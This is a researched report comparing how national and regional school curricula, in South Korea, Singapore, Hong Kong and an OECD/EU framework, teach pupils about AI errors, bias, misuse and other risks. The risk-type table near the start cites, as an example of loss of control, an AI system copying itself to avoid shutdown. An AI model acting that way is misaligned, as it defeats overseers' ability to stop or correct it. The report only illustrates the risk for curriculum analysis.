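# How national and state school curricula cover the limits, harms and risks of AI

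## What counts as AI risk content and what each kind of evidence can show

School systems in many countries have recently begun teaching pupils about artificial intelligence (AI), in computing lessons or in separate courses, and part of that teaching covers how AI goes wrong. *K-12 AI curricula* (2022), a study by the UN education agency UNESCO, looked at government-endorsed AI curricula from kindergarten to the end of secondary school. UNESCO wrote to 193 member states and found 11 with such a curriculum in use. By the 2025–26 school year, the United Arab Emirates and parts of China required AI lessons, but few other countries had moved from strategy papers to teaching, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of AI data from Stanford University's HAI institute. School systems differ in whether pupils must learn that AI can fail or do harm, in which subject, and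 for how many hours, so comparing them requires a fixed definition of what to look for.

### Six types of risk

AI risk content is anything pupils are to learn about how AI fails, how it does harm, how people misuse it, or how it might escape human control. In a curriculum it usually takes the form of a learning outcome, a sentence stating what a pupil should know or be able to do. (South Korea calls this an achievement standard, and US states call it a standard.)

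AI risk content falls into six types. *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (OECD / European Union, 2026), a framework of AI competences for primary and secondary pupils, includes classroom examples of five of them.

| Risk type | Plain example | Activity in the OECD / European Union framework |
|---|---|---|
| Errors and limits | A chatbot gives a confident answer that is false | Pupils check an AI tool's restaurant tips for a tourist against other sources |
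| Bias and privacy | A hiring program ranks women lower because most past hires were men | Pupils explore why facial recognition works better for some groups than for others |
| Misuse such as deepfakes and fraud | A caller clones a grandchild's voice to ask for money | Pupils evaluate real cases in which someone used AI to influence an event, for instance through disinformation |
| Effects on the user such as dependence | A pupil can no longer start an essay without a chatbot | Pupils look for chatbot features, such as "streak" counts, that may keep people engaged |
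| Effects on society such as jobs and energy use | A translation agency replaces its junior staff with software | Pupils research how data centres affect different communities |
| Loss of human control and mass-casualty misuse | An AI system copies itself elsewhere to avoid a shutdown; a group uses AI to design a biological weapon | None in the framework's foundational domain |

Some types of AI risk are easy to confuse. A face recognition system that identifies the wrong person has made an error, but if it does so mostly with one ethnic group, the lesson is about bias. Ordinary misuse differs from mass-casualty misuse in scale. Some outcomes belong to two types, and assigning them to only one loses information.

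Loss of human control, the risk that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, is the type of risk most open to false positives. In the framework's "Manage AI" domain, pupils "maintain oversight" of the tools they have chosen for a piece of work, which is a different subject from systems that resist correction. UNESCO's list of outcomes includes "Understands that humans control AI and machine learning". A keyword search for "control" would count this as coverage, even though it is close to the opposite of the risk.

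### Teaching about AI, teaching with AI, and rules on its use

Stanford HAI distinguishes three terms that public discussion often confuses. AI in education means that teachers or pupils use AI tools for their work in any subject. AI literacy is a basic understanding of how AI works, how to use it, and the risks of using it. AI education is AI literacy plus the technical skills to build AI systems. Risk content is therefore part of both AI literacy and AI education.

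Programmes with "AI" in their names may use AI without teaching pupils about it. South Korea introduced "AI textbooks" in primary schools in March 2025 and reversed course a few months later, after parents and teachers objected. Stanford HAI classes them as AI in education because they used AI but were not about it. Estonia's AI Leap pilot, which gives 20,000 students and 3,000 teachers access to AI learning applications, belongs in the same category. Pupils could use such software every day without being taught why it invents facts.

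Stanford HAI's phrase "the risks of usage" is a little narrow for studying risk content, since it leaves out someone who is refused a loan by an AI system they never used. The OECD abstract for the new framework refers to risks AI presents "to oneself and others", which includes that person.

Rules on AI use are easy to mistake for curriculum because they use many of the same terms. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) coded 36 documents from 35 US states and Puerto Rico, and found algorithmic bias and data privacy each in 97% of them. These documents are mostly written for staff: 97% address school administrators and 94% address teachers, while only 22% address students directly. A passage on bias may be there to help a district choose software, and it doesn't require schools to teach about bias. Stated learning outcomes for pupils are much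 rarer than guidance. Stanford HAI counted 30 states with AI guidance in January 2026, and six whose adopted computer science standards had significant AI content.

### From official text to what pupils know

Even a clear outcome in the right kind of document shows only what pupils are meant to learn. Education researchers distinguish between the intended, taught and learned curriculum, using a model that grew out of international mathematics testing. *Intended, Implemented, and Attained Mathematics and Science Curricula at the Eighth Grade* (Bakan Kalaycioglu, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) applies this model to TIMSS 2023, an international study of mathematics and science achievement. The intended curriculum is the set of goals and standards that national or regional authorities have approved. The taught curriculum ("implemented" in the paper) is what happens in classrooms, including the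 content and materials teachers select. The learned curriculum ("attained" in the paper) is the knowledge and skill pupils can demonstrate, typically on a test.

Even in physics, a long-established school subject, teachers in many countries reported that their pupils had covered fewer topics than the official curriculum specified. Bakan Kalaycioglu and colleagues also cite earlier research finding that schools most often drop abstract or complex topics, components that depend on technology, end-of-year material, and content that does not match high-stakes exams. AI risk content fits several of those descriptions, so a line about it in an official document is probably weaker evidence of teaching than a line about fractions.

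It is harder still to infer what pupils have learned from what they were taught. Across the four science areas in TIMSS, the average correlation within countries between the share of topics taught and pupils' scores was close to zero, from −0.01 to 0.02. Teaching may still affect scores. If nearly all the pupils in a country have covered the same topics, coverage varies too little to correlate with scores, and teachers' reports may not match what pupils were shown. Still, the result is a reason not to infer pupils' knowledge from a list of topics.

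Official texts also differ in force. Statutory text binds schools by law. Guidance is a recommendation from a recognised authority, and schools may depart from it. Optional material, such as a lesson pack, has even less force. The competence framework is optional. The European Commission's *New AI Literacy Framework helps schools prepare learners* presents it as a "common reference", and Rowe (2026), in a launch note that shares the framework's title, describes it as a flexible classroom resource rather than an additional subject.

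Guidance can matter more than its legal status suggests. Memon and colleagues point out that organisations often comply with it in anticipation of enforcement, and that it sometimes becomes law, as when the US Department of Justice turned existing web accessibility guidelines into requirements under disability law. These are reasons to record guidance, though separately from statutory text.

Whether a text binds schools is separate from whether it binds pupils. A government can write official standards for an elective, which schools may choose not to offer or pupils may choose not to take. Arkansas wrote AI standards for an elective in grades 9 to 12. Many schools can offer a course that few students take. In 2024–25, 60% of US public high schools offered basic computer science, but in the 42 states with participation data, 6.1% of students took computer science.

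### Where in the timetable risk content can sit

Anyone who reads only the computing syllabus will miss AI risk content in other subjects. Similarly, in TIMSS, Uzbekistan's official science curriculum contained none of the study's earth science topics, but teachers reported that pupils had covered 98% of them, because the country teaches earth science in geography.

For AI the usual place is informatics, the subject about computing and data that some countries call computing or computer science. Errors and biased data fit well there, since pupils can train a small model on poor data and watch it fail. Other risks have a more natural home elsewhere:

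- Citizenship lessons deal with rights, law and democracy, and so with disinformation, surveillance and the effects of AI on work.
- Ethics lessons can take up fairness and who is responsible when a machine decides. UNESCO reported that the United Arab Emirates had put AI into moral education and social studies as well as computing, science, mathematics and language.
- Health and relationships lessons suit sexual deepfakes and emotional attachment to chatbots, neither of which requires any knowledge of programming.
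- Media literacy, meaning lessons on how to judge news, images and their sources, suits faked video and fluent text that happens to be false.
- A separate AI course can in principle cover all six types, though often only for the pupils who choose it.

The remaining possibility is a cross-curricular competence, a skill that every subject is supposed to develop, usually with no hours of its own. The new framework treats ethics in a similar way. Rowe explains that ethics runs through all the competences rather than being a separate topic, because ethical judgment is inseparable from learning with and about AI. This makes sense, because a pupil who meets a false AI answer in history learns something that a general warning in computing might not convey. But if every teacher shares the responsibility, each may leave it to the others, and no exam will show that the material was missed. Whether it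 is taught depends on schools assigning the work to someone, which a curriculum document may not do.

### Why coders disagree

After finding the right documents, a researcher still has to sort the sentences in them. Two outcomes from the framework's foundational domain show how much the sorting can vary.

"Explain how AI could be used to amplify societal biases" is clear because it names a harm and a teacher can tell whether a pupil has explained it. It falls under bias and privacy, but its advanced level also covers companies and institutions that deploy AI to serve their own interests, with disinformation as an example, so a coder could reasonably add misuse.

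"Recognise AI's role and influence in different contexts" is vague, much like the common curriculum phrase "discuss the impact of AI on society". It names no harm, so a school could meet the requirement with a positive lesson on AI in medicine. At the basic level, pupils play a game sorting devices and apps by whether they use AI, and no risk comes up. At the advanced level, they examine chatbots that may aim to persuade rather than inform, which is clearly an effect on the user. A coder should therefore record one risk type from the full page but none from the headline sentence alone. A coder who assumes that "influence" includes jobs and elections might record two or three.

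Careful method narrows this problem without removing it. In the study by Memon and colleagues, two people independently answered 28 yes-or-no questions about each document and agreed 86.3% of the time. Some of that agreement is luck, which Cohen's kappa corrects for:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two coders' kappa was 0.73, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement of about 49%. After the coders settled their differences, the team checked the results with an AI model. The model flagged 145 of the 1,080 codes, and on review the researchers accepted its answer for 60, nearly 6% of all codes. The coders mostly had to decide whether a topic appeared at all. Sorting vague outcomes into risk types is harder, so agreement is likely to be lower.

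The disagreement also biases comparisons between countries. Curricula vary a good deal in how specific they are, and coders can find more in one with detailed notes under each outcome than in one that gives a single broad sentence and leaves the rest to teachers. The first may appear to cover more risks only because it is more detailed.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Curriculum documents can show what a government intends and how firmly, but not that any lesson took place. Hour counts show how much time the timetable gives to AI. They seldom isolate the share for risks, and where they do, as in UNESCO's figures, the share may be an official's estimate. Curriculum mapping, which checks a curriculum line by line against a fixed list of outcomes, can find missing topics, but it depends on how coders interpret vague lines and may count a passing mention the same as a term's work. Surveys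 give more direct evidence of teaching, but they depend on memory and on how people interpret the questions. In TIMSS, a topic that teachers report as taught may have been taught by a colleague in an earlier year. Measuring what pupils have learned requires a test. PISA, the OECD's international assessment of 15-year-olds, will include media and AI literacy for the first time in 2029, according to *AI Literacy Framework published by OECD and the European Commission* (KI-Campus, 2026).

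## South Korea's curriculum documents

South Korea has one national curriculum for primary, middle and high schools. The Ministry of Education revises it about every six years, according to a talk by the mathematics educator Kyungwon Lee in the National Academies' *Curriculum Development and Policy Implementation* (2026). The minister issues the curriculum as an official notice, so it counts as a statutory text rather than guidance. The Ministry finalised the current version, the 2022 revised curriculum, on 22 December 2022. OpenAI had released ChatGPT about three weeks earlier, so the curriculum's drafters had almost no experience of the chatbots that pupils now use.

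### A slow phase-in

Schools are adopting the new curriculum a few grades at a time, and the remaining grades stay on the 2015 curriculum for now. Yoo reported the schedule, based on the Ministry's announcement, in *Full Implementation of High School Credit System from 2025*.

| School year | Primary (grades 1–6) | Middle school (grades 7–9) | High school (grades 10–12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Grades 1–2 | None | None |
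| 2025 | Grades 1–4 | Grade 7 | Grade 10 |
| 2026 | All grades | Grades 7–8 | Grades 10–11 |
| 2027 | All grades | All grades | All grades |

Primary schools teach about AI in grades 5 and 6 (roughly ages 10 to 12), so pupils first studied the new content in 2026, more than three years after the Ministry finished writing it. Pupils in grade 12 that year will leave school without having followed the new curriculum.

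The delay meant that textbook publishers wrote their books after ChatGPT's release, and they were free to warn pupils about invented answers even where no achievement standard required it. The curriculum doesn't show whether they did, but *2022 개정 실과 교과서 정보영역 비교 분석*, a comparison of nine primary textbooks, found that most followed the curriculum's content closely and some cut it down.

### Compulsory hours and elective courses

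Korean primary schools teach computing as part of practical arts, alongside household and technical skills, rather than as a separate informatics subject. Yoo reported that informatics would grow from 17 hours to at least 34 in practical arts, and from 34 hours to at least 68 in middle school. In a 34-week school year, the new minimums come to one lesson a fortnight across grades 5 and 6, and two lessons a week for one year of middle school.

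It is unclear whether all 34 hours of primary-school informatics come from practical arts. 정's *2022 개정 실과(기술ㆍ가정) 교육과정 시안에 대한 비판적 검토* criticised a draft of the new practical arts curriculum for keeping informatics at 17 hours and connecting poorly with the middle-school subject. Either the Ministry raised the number in the final text, or some of the 34 hours come from outside practical arts, for instance from time that schools can fill as they choose. In the second case, the extra hours depend a good deal on the school.

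The 2022 primary curriculum gives informatics more lessons but does not add required content. 김 and 이, in *2022 개정 교육과정 초등 정보교육 내용체계 연구*, found the same number of achievement standards for informatics as in 2015. Besides the added lessons, they list a separate area for informatics within practical arts and closer links to the secondary standards as changes. Teachers may use the extra time to cover AI in more depth, including its faults, but they could equally spend it on programming.

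These hours cover informatics as a whole, and AI is only one part of it. *Computing Curricula 2020에 기반한 국내 초∙중등 정보 교육과정 내용 요소 분석* (정, 김 and 이, 2023) compared the old and new content with international guidelines for university computing degrees. The new middle-school curriculum matched 11 of the guidelines' knowledge elements, and "intelligent systems (AI)" was one of two additions. Primary practical arts matched five, and its additions were the basics of computing systems and digital design, not AI. The comparison may have missed a short hands-on AI unit for 11-year-olds because the guidelines were written for degree courses. It also counts only topics, so it shows that AI entered middle-school informatics but not whether pupils learn how AI fails.

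In high school, AI courses are elective. Informatics is not among the common subjects that Yoo lists for pupils' first year, which are Korean, mathematics, English, social studies, science, Korean history and science experiments.

| Stage | Course | Time | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary, grades 5–6 | Informatics within practical arts | At least 34 hours | Compulsory |
| Middle school | Informatics | At least 68 hours | Compulsory |
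| High school | Informatics | Usually 4 credits | Elective |
| High school | Introduction to Artificial Intelligence; Data Science; Software and Daily Life | Usually 4 credits each | Elective, new in this curriculum |
| High school | AI Mathematics | Usually 4 credits | Elective |

One credit is 16 lessons of 50 minutes, so a four-credit course has 64 lessons. That is close to the whole middle-school allocation, but the course is only about 2% of the 192 credits a pupil needs to graduate. A pupil who picks Introduction to Artificial Intelligence could spend a good part of those lessons on risks. A pupil who picks none of these courses has no informatics lessons after about age 15.

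A course with AI in its title may also teach little about risk. Lee says AI Mathematics covers the concepts behind AI, such as matrices, vectors, functions and derivatives. The course is AI education in Stanford HAI's sense, but nothing in Lee's description concerns harm.

A shortage of teachers limits what schools can teach in any of these hours. 박, 한 and colleagues (2023) judged in *인공지능 인재양성 및 재직자 훈련 시스템 구축 방안* that there were still too few capable AI teachers as the Ministry prepared to expand AI teaching.

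### What high-school Informatics expects of pupils

The elective called Informatics has five areas: computing systems, data, algorithms and programming, artificial intelligence, and digital culture. Each area has a code, such as [12정01] for computing systems and [12정02] for data. 전 and 김 (2025) list the areas in *2022 개정 교육과정에 따른 최소 성취수준 보장지도 자료*, a guide from the Korea Institute for Curriculum and Evaluation for teachers whose pupils are at risk of failing. They write that an achievement standard can concern knowledge, skills, or values and attitudes. Risk content could fall under any of these. For example, a pupil might know that training data can be skewed, be able to test for it, or care about it.

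The guide sets out what pupils at the lowest passing level should be able to do. In one line on computing systems, pupils are to predict how the internet of things (everyday objects that exchange data over a network) will change individual lives and society. A lesson based on this line could cover surveillance or lost jobs, but the line names no harm.

For this line the guide offers an imaginary diary entry from July 2030. The writer's house turns on the lights automatically, a car drives without a licence-holder, and a watch detects a health problem in the writer's mother. An advertising screen suggests products chosen for the writer, and a bracelet detects the writer's mood so that an AI speaker can play a suitable song. Pupils then choose three changes that impressed them and explain why. The model answers are all benefits: less traffic, earlier warning of illness, and a shirt that adjusts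 to the temperature. The diary mentions that people must pay attention to security, but in the next sentence new security technology reassures the writer. A teacher could easily use the advertising screen or the bracelet to start a discussion of privacy, but the model answers include nothing to prompt one.

The data area comes closer to AI risk content. At the lowest passing level, pupils should accept the importance of managing and protecting data and of the social and ethical side of big data analysis. A coder could file this under bias and privacy, but only loosely, because it concerns data in general, with no mention of what might go wrong. 전 and 김 suggest that pupils make a chart from data the teacher supplies and then put the ethical point in their own words.

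Passing the course is weak evidence that a pupil has learned any of this. To earn the credits, a pupil must attend two-thirds of the lessons and reach 40% achievement in the subject overall, so someone who does well in programming and networks could pass while learning little from the AI and digital culture areas. The guide's chapter on AI is six pages long, compared with 12 to 14 pages for each of the three areas before it.

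### Korean language, social studies and moral education

Outside computing, the most promising change is in Korean language classes. The Ministry added a "media" area to the subject in primary and middle school, citing the importance of media literacy, and created high-school electives such as Media Communication. Teachers could use the new area to teach about deepfakes and false chatbot answers, but Yoo's report doesn't mention AI when discussing it, and a class could cover only advertising and newspapers.

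In social studies, the Ministry reworked the verbs in the achievement standards, such as "understand" and "explore", so that lessons would allow different answers. This suits questions like whether AI will destroy more jobs than it creates. It also leaves more to the teacher, so it is harder to tell from the text whether pupils will hear about a particular harm. Yoo names no AI content for social studies and does not discuss moral education.

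### The plan of November 2025

In November 2025, the Ministry published a plan to develop AI skills across the whole population. *韩国实施全民人工智能教育战略* (董, 2026), an article in a Chinese education newspaper, describes three strands that run from primary school to university: basic understanding, ethics and safety, and collaborative application. The ethics and safety strand covers AI ethics, data privacy, the transparency of algorithms and critical thinking. For schools, the article mentions lessons that combine AI with other subjects and "question-asking schools" meant to build critical thinking.

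As 董 describes it, the plan makes ethics more visible than the hours and course titles of 2022 did. But a plan can direct money and training towards a subject without adding achievement standards to the curriculum, and 董 mentions no new ones.

Some of 董's details also need care. 董 says that digital textbooks have spread from three subjects to many, but Lee told the National Academies workshop that the AI mathematics textbooks had changed from textbooks to supplementary material. 董 also says that informatics in primary and secondary schools has changed from elective to compulsory. That fits the hours in practical arts and middle-school informatics, but not the high-school courses Yoo describes.

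### Criticism in 2026

Seven months after the plan, primary schools were still teaching AI as a single unit of practical arts. 권 (2026) criticises this in *초등생 절반이 챗GPT 쓰는데…AI 교육은 여전히 '실과 한 단원'* ("Half of primary pupils use ChatGPT, but AI education is still 'one unit of practical arts'"). 권 cites a 2025 Korea Press Foundation survey in which 67.6% of teenagers and older children had used AI in the past week, as had 51.2% of primary pupils. Regular AI teaching begins only in grade 5, and 권 says many children already use AI to search and chat by then.

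권 reports that Kim Soo-hwan, a professor at Chongshin University and vice-president of the Korean Association of Computer Education, said the 2022 curriculum could not cover generative AI because the technology had only just appeared. The dates support this explanation. Lee made the same point at the workshop and added that future revisions will need more explicit national guidance.

The other claim, which is 권's own, is that the curriculum entirely omits hallucination (a model's confident invention of facts), bias, the reliability of information and a possible decline in thinking skills. Timing is a plausible explanation for the omission of hallucination and the effects of chatbots on thinking, but it can't explain a lack of content on bias, which researchers were discussing well before 2022. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the data ethics in high-school Informatics, though 권 may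 have meant only primary schools.

Kim also said that primary schools have far too few hours and that no coherent sequence connects primary, middle and high school. According to 董, the Ministry had already called for such a sequence in a May 2020 plan, and 정 found the link to middle school too weak in the 2022 draft. However, 김 and 이 say the new standards connect better to secondary informatics, so the Ministry seems to have made some progress without satisfying its critics.

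### The AI ethics study and the next revision

In July 2026 the Korea Foundation for the Advancement of Science and Creativity, a public body, had just begun a study of what schools should teach about AI ethics and how it could fit with existing subjects. *딥페이크 가해자 10명 중 6명이 '10대'…정부, AI윤리교육 만든다* (송, 2026) links the study to teenage crime. According to its headline, six in ten deepfake offenders are teenagers. Police caught 3,557 people for online sexual offences of all kinds, including deepfakes, between November 2024 and October 2025, up 48% from 2,406 the year before. These cases help explain why the government's aims for the new teaching start with deepfakes and violations of other people's rights.

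The foundation is to survey pupils and teachers and produce a guideline by the end of 2026. It plans to focus on what pupils should consider when they use generative AI, such as the risk of exposing personal information. The guideline is meant for use within the current curriculum, so it won't change what schools must teach.

*A Study on Content Elements for Technology-Ethics Integrated AI Education* (Choe and Cho, 2025) offers a more systematic proposal. It divides South Korea's national AI ethics standards among school levels according to how abstract, complex and practicable each standard is. The aim is for pupils to learn the ethics together with the technology. The proposal has no official force, but the foundation could use a scheme like this as a starting point.

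Local authorities can also act before the Ministry does. 김 (2026), in *AI에 답 맡기는 학생들…교육 현장, AI 활용 원칙 세운다*, reports that Seoul's education office tested pupils' AI and digital literacy in September 2026. The test covered whether pupils can judge AI output critically and use AI responsibly, as well as how well they can operate it. The office intends to use the results to plan lessons and follow-up teaching. It is trying to measure the learned curriculum in one city, on skills for which national requirements remain limited.

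A binding change would normally have to wait for the next revision, due around 2028 if the Ministry keeps to its cycle of about six years. The 2022 curriculum takes until 2027 to reach every grade, and at the same pace a 2028 curriculum would reach every grade around 2033. The Ministry could amend individual subjects sooner, but neither 송 nor 권 reports a date for this.

### Which of the six risk types appear

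Neither Yoo nor 권 quotes an achievement standard on AI, and 전 and 김's lines on computing systems and data cover only related topics, so we can classify the 2022 curriculum by type of risk only provisionally. The later documents are easier to classify because their descriptions mention specific concerns.

| Risk type | 2022 curriculum | November 2025 plan, as 董 describes it | 2026 ethics study, as 송 describes it |
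|---|---|---|---|
| Errors and limits | Missing, according to 권 | Critical thinking, with no specific error named | Not among the stated priorities |
| Bias and privacy | Data protection and data ethics in elective Informatics; bias missing, according to 권 | Data privacy and transparent algorithms | Exposure of personal information |
| Misuse such as deepfakes and fraud | Possible in the media area of Korean language | Not named | Deepfakes and violations of rights |
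| Effects on the user | Missing, according to 권 | Not named | Not among the stated priorities |
| Effects on society | Social change from connected devices, in elective Informatics | Not named | Not among the stated priorities |
| Loss of human control and mass-casualty misuse | No mention in the accounts above | Not named | Not among the stated priorities |

Privacy has the broadest support, and deepfakes became prominent only after teenagers had begun using them to commit offences. Dependence on chatbots may gain attention in a similar way. Two professors at Seoul National University of Education told 김 that pupils who keep relying on AI to think for them may stop thinking for themselves, and one of them wants AI literacy to include the ability to doubt and check AI's answers.

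None of these descriptions covers loss of human control. A keyword search for "safety" could mislead, because the topics listed under that word in the 2025 plan are ethics, privacy, transparency and critical thinking. If an achievement standard on loss of control exists, it is most likely in Introduction to Artificial Intelligence, which only pupils who choose the course would study.

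## Curriculum documents in Singapore and Hong Kong

Singapore and Hong Kong each run their schools through a single education authority, and both introduced AI lessons within about two years of ChatGPT's release. Singapore's pupils learn about digital harm mostly in lessons on conduct and wellbeing, and its courses on AI itself are short or optional. Hong Kong instead includes a few lessons on ethics and society in a technical module on how AI works.

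### Singapore's Cyber Wellness lessons

Character and Citizenship Education (CCE) is Singapore's school subject for values, wellbeing and citizenship. Woodgrove Secondary School's *Character and Citizenship Education* lists six content areas, including mental health, sexuality education and Cyber Wellness, which covers life online. One aim on Springdale Primary School's *Cyberwellness* page is for pupils to "be safe and responsible users of ICT" (information and communication technology).

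Pupils in Primary 1 and 2, aged about 7 and 8, start with basic online safety rules. Later in primary school, they learn about scams and false information. OpenGov Asia, summarising an older Ministry of Education statement, reported that primary pupils learn to check whether online sources are credible. Secondary and pre-university pupils, aged about 13 to 18, learn how fake news, fraud and phishing scams spread and what consequences they have.

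Every pupil takes these lessons. Upper secondary pupils across Singapore have followed the current version since the start of 2022, according to The New Paper's *Cyber-wellness lessons for upper secondary school students to weave in real-life scenarios*. The newspaper reported that schools would spend about 50% more time on cyber wellness, but did not say how much time they had spent before.

AI does not appear in any of these aims or topics. Much of the content still applies to it, since a phone call with a cloned voice is a scam, and a pupil who has learned to check sources has some protection against a deepfake. The content applies less well to chatbot errors, because lessons on scams teach pupils to ask who is trying to deceive them and why, and a chatbot can invent a fact without anyone intending to deceive. It applies even less to bias, since a biased hiring program can reject someone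 however well they behave online.

The Ministry updated its pre-university *Character & Citizenship Education (CCE) Syllabus* (2021) in July 2025, which shows that it can revise the subject without waiting for a new curriculum.

### Code for Fun and AI for Fun

Code for Fun is a 10-hour introduction to programming from the Ministry of Education and the Infocomm Media Development Authority, the government agency for the digital industry. It began in 2014 as an optional pilot. VietnamPlus reported that the government later made it compulsory in upper primary and left it optional in secondary schools. Punggol View Primary School's *Code For Fun* outline, for pupils aged about 12, covers computational thinking, simple code to move a robot, and emerging technology, followed by an AI activity booklet.

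The learning outcome closest to AI risk content is in IMDA's *Code for Fun for Primary Schools*. Pupils are to discover how technologies such as AI and cybersecurity "are part of, and influence our daily lives", but the outcome does not mention any harms.

AI for Fun, a newer set of elective modules, is available from 2025. Each module takes five to 10 hours, and pupils might train a smart robot to respond to signals, according to *New "AI for Fun" Modules for Students* from the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI). Secondary pupils get 10 hours on prompt engineering (wording instructions so that a model gives better results) and designing things with generative AI, according to IMDA's *Code for Fun*.

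Ang reported in *Classes on AI to be offered to all primary & secondary school* (2024) that pupils would also learn about ethical uses of AI. That phrase covers only pupils' own use of AI.

Schools choose each autumn whether to apply for the classes, so the government's offer to all pupils, reported in Ang's headline, does not mean that all pupils take them. IMDA's *AI for Fun for Primary Schools* explains that pupils must first have completed Code for Fun or something comparable, and that a primary school may take one or both of the modules.

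### Singapore's examined computing courses

Pupils in Singapore can choose computing as an examined subject from Secondary 3, at about age 15. From 2026, schools teach it at three levels, of which G3 is the most demanding. The Ministry of Education's *G3 Computing Teaching and Learning Syllabus* has a module called "Impact of Computing", alongside modules on programming, spreadsheets and networking. At A level, for ages 17 and 18, Nanyang Junior College (NYJC) lists modules called "Social, Ethical and Security Impact of Computing" and "Emerging Technologies".

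These modules are well suited to content on AI risks, and the exam gives teachers a reason to teach them. But few schools have offered the subject. PAP's *Greater emphasis on cyber wellness and mental health education in schools*, an article from before 2021, reported that 30 secondary schools were due to offer O-level Computing, up from 22. The new G1 and G2 levels should make the subject available to more pupils.

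The Ministry's account of AI in the 2026 syllabuses is mainly economic. In the introduction to the *G2 Computing Syllabus*, it predicts "significant changes to the way we learn, work and play" and then discusses companies' need for digital transformation. A pupil could infer that AI will change jobs, but the passage presents this change as something to prepare for, not as a possible harm.

| Part of the curriculum | Usual ages | Time | Who takes it |
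|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Wellness, within CCE | 7–18 | About 50% more than before the reform | All pupils |
| Code for Fun, primary | 11–12 | 10 hours | All pupils |
| Code for Fun, secondary | From 13 | 10 hours | Pupils whose schools opt in |
| AI for Fun | From about 11 | 5–10 hours | Pupils whose schools opt in |
| Computing, G1 to G3 | 15–16 | An examined course | Pupils who choose it |
| A-level Computing | 17–18 | An examined course | Pupils who choose it |

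### Hong Kong's AI module and its status

Hong Kong's Education Bureau launched its "Module on Artificial Intelligence for Junior Secondary Level" in June 2023, for pupils aged about 12 to 14. In the launch circular, *Curriculum Modules on Innovation and Technology Education* (2023), the Bureau advised schools to spend 10 to 14 hours on it within ICT lessons. RTHK's *Ethics matter in junior secondary AI curriculum* (2023) specifies that this is the total for all three years of junior secondary school. The circular also introduced a coding module for upper primary pupils, with 10 to 14 hours in every year, so a child who follows both modules spends about three times as long on coding as on AI.

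The Bureau's wording leaves it unclear whether schools must teach the AI module. The Bureau launched the module "for all publicly-funded schools to adopt" and wrote that it expected them to build AI into their junior secondary teaching, but it only "advised" them on the number of hours. This is strong guidance from the body that funds the schools, but not a statutory requirement.

The Bureau surveyed publicly funded schools in late 2025 and received 1,011 replies. Its published summary covers teachers' use of AI tools and has no figure for how many schools teach the module.

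### The hours for ethics and society

The module has three booklets, with 21 lessons of 35 minutes each, or 12.25 hours in total. The Hong Kong Education Bureau's *AI Curriculum for Junior Secondary Students* (2023), the teacher's version of Booklet 2, lists the units in each booklet.

| Booklet | Lessons | Lessons on ethics, work or society |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | AI Ethical Principles |
| 2 | 8 | AI Ethical Issues; AI and Future of Work (I); Societal Impact of AI (I) |
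| 3 | 6 | AI and Future of Work (II); Societal Impact of AI (II) |
| Total | 21 | 6 lessons, or 3.5 hours |

These six lessons are 29% of the module, or 38% if both group project lessons are counted. The unit list therefore doesn't support the South China Morning Post editorial *AI is here to stay and must be embraced*, which put the share on ethics and social impact at almost half. The six lessons also aren't wholly about risk. Only one of the four parts of the first lesson on societal impact is about AI harming society. The others define social good, give examples of AI serving it, and explain how to design AI for it.

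Some risk content is in the technical lessons. In "AI Basics (II)", pupils spend 15 minutes making an image classifier that tells cats from dogs less accurate. They train it on one picture of each animal, then add rabbits and elephants to the training data, then use ten dog pictures and one cat picture. Each time, they test the model and explain why it does worse. This is probably the booklet's best teaching of errors, because pupils cause the fault themselves. The last exercise also shows how a model can fail a group that is rare in its data, although the booklet doesn't relate this to people at that point.

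The same lesson introduces ChatGPT, then about seven months old. Pupils ask the chatbot questions about generative AI, including one about its limitations, and are warned that not all its answers are true. The exercise doesn't include checking the answers against another source.

### What pupils do in the ethics lesson

In "AI Ethical Issues", also in Booklet 2, the stated outcomes include being able to "identify the possible risks in the use of AI technologies". The lesson takes five principles from UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and covers them in 35 minutes:

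- For transparency (3 minutes), pupils see an image recognition model label a banana as a toaster after someone places a colourful sticker beside it.
- For justice and fairness (8 minutes), they consider AI that screens video interviews for jobs. The model answers mention gender and age bias, plain mistakes, and applicants' discomfort with a non-human interviewer.
- For beneficence, meaning that AI should do good and no harm (5 minutes), they discuss airport security robots.
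- For responsibility (10 minutes), they decide what a self-driving car should do when someone must die, and who should make that decision.
- For privacy (6 minutes), they list the personal data that a phone collects and when it does so.

The remaining three minutes introduce the UNESCO recommendation.

The material on hiring and privacy is specific enough that a teacher could tell whether a pupil had understood it. The robot task is weaker. Its introduction mentions that AI has security and military uses, but the only question is about what good the robots do, and the model answers are all about safer airports. The self-driving car dilemma takes up the most time, although it is rare, and it directs attention to the choices people program into a machine. A car that fails to detect a pedestrian would be a more ordinary example of AI causing harm.

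One assessment question is how to balance accuracy against transparency for the people an algorithm affects. The model answer is only that accuracy should give way "if necessary", though experts disagree on the question.

### Hong Kong's 2026 framework

The Bureau does not appear to have revised the module since its launch. Its page *Innovation and Technology Education* lists 31 July 2023 as the last update for all three booklets, and staff were still recommending the same 10 to 14 hours in a November 2025 presentation. The larger change came in June 2026, when the Bureau published the *Blueprint for Digital Education Development in Primary and Secondary Schools* along with an AI literacy framework that has outcomes for every age group.

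| Stage | Usual ages | Main outcomes on risk |
|---|---|---|
| Lower primary | 6–8 | Know that AI content may be false; protect personal data |
| Upper primary | 9–11 | Identify deepfakes and misinformation; fact-check AI answers |
| Junior secondary | 12–14 | Know about bias, hallucination, over-reliance, and AI's effects on workers and energy demand |
| Senior secondary | 15–17 | Analyse types and causes of algorithmic bias; weigh benefits and risks to society |

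Many of these outcomes are clear enough to teach and test. "Be aware of the consequences of over-reliance on AI", for instance, names a harm to the user that is missing from the ethics lesson of 2023. (The Bureau had already added excessive dependence on technology to a separate information literacy framework in 2024.)

The framework also covers AI risks outside computing lessons. In a sample lesson for Citizenship, Economics and Society, a junior secondary subject, pupils watch deepfake videos and discuss people who use them for profit or to cause chaos. They learn to look for odd blinking and distorted edges, and to compare a video's claims with other sources. The visual clues will become less useful as video generators improve, but checking other sources should still work.

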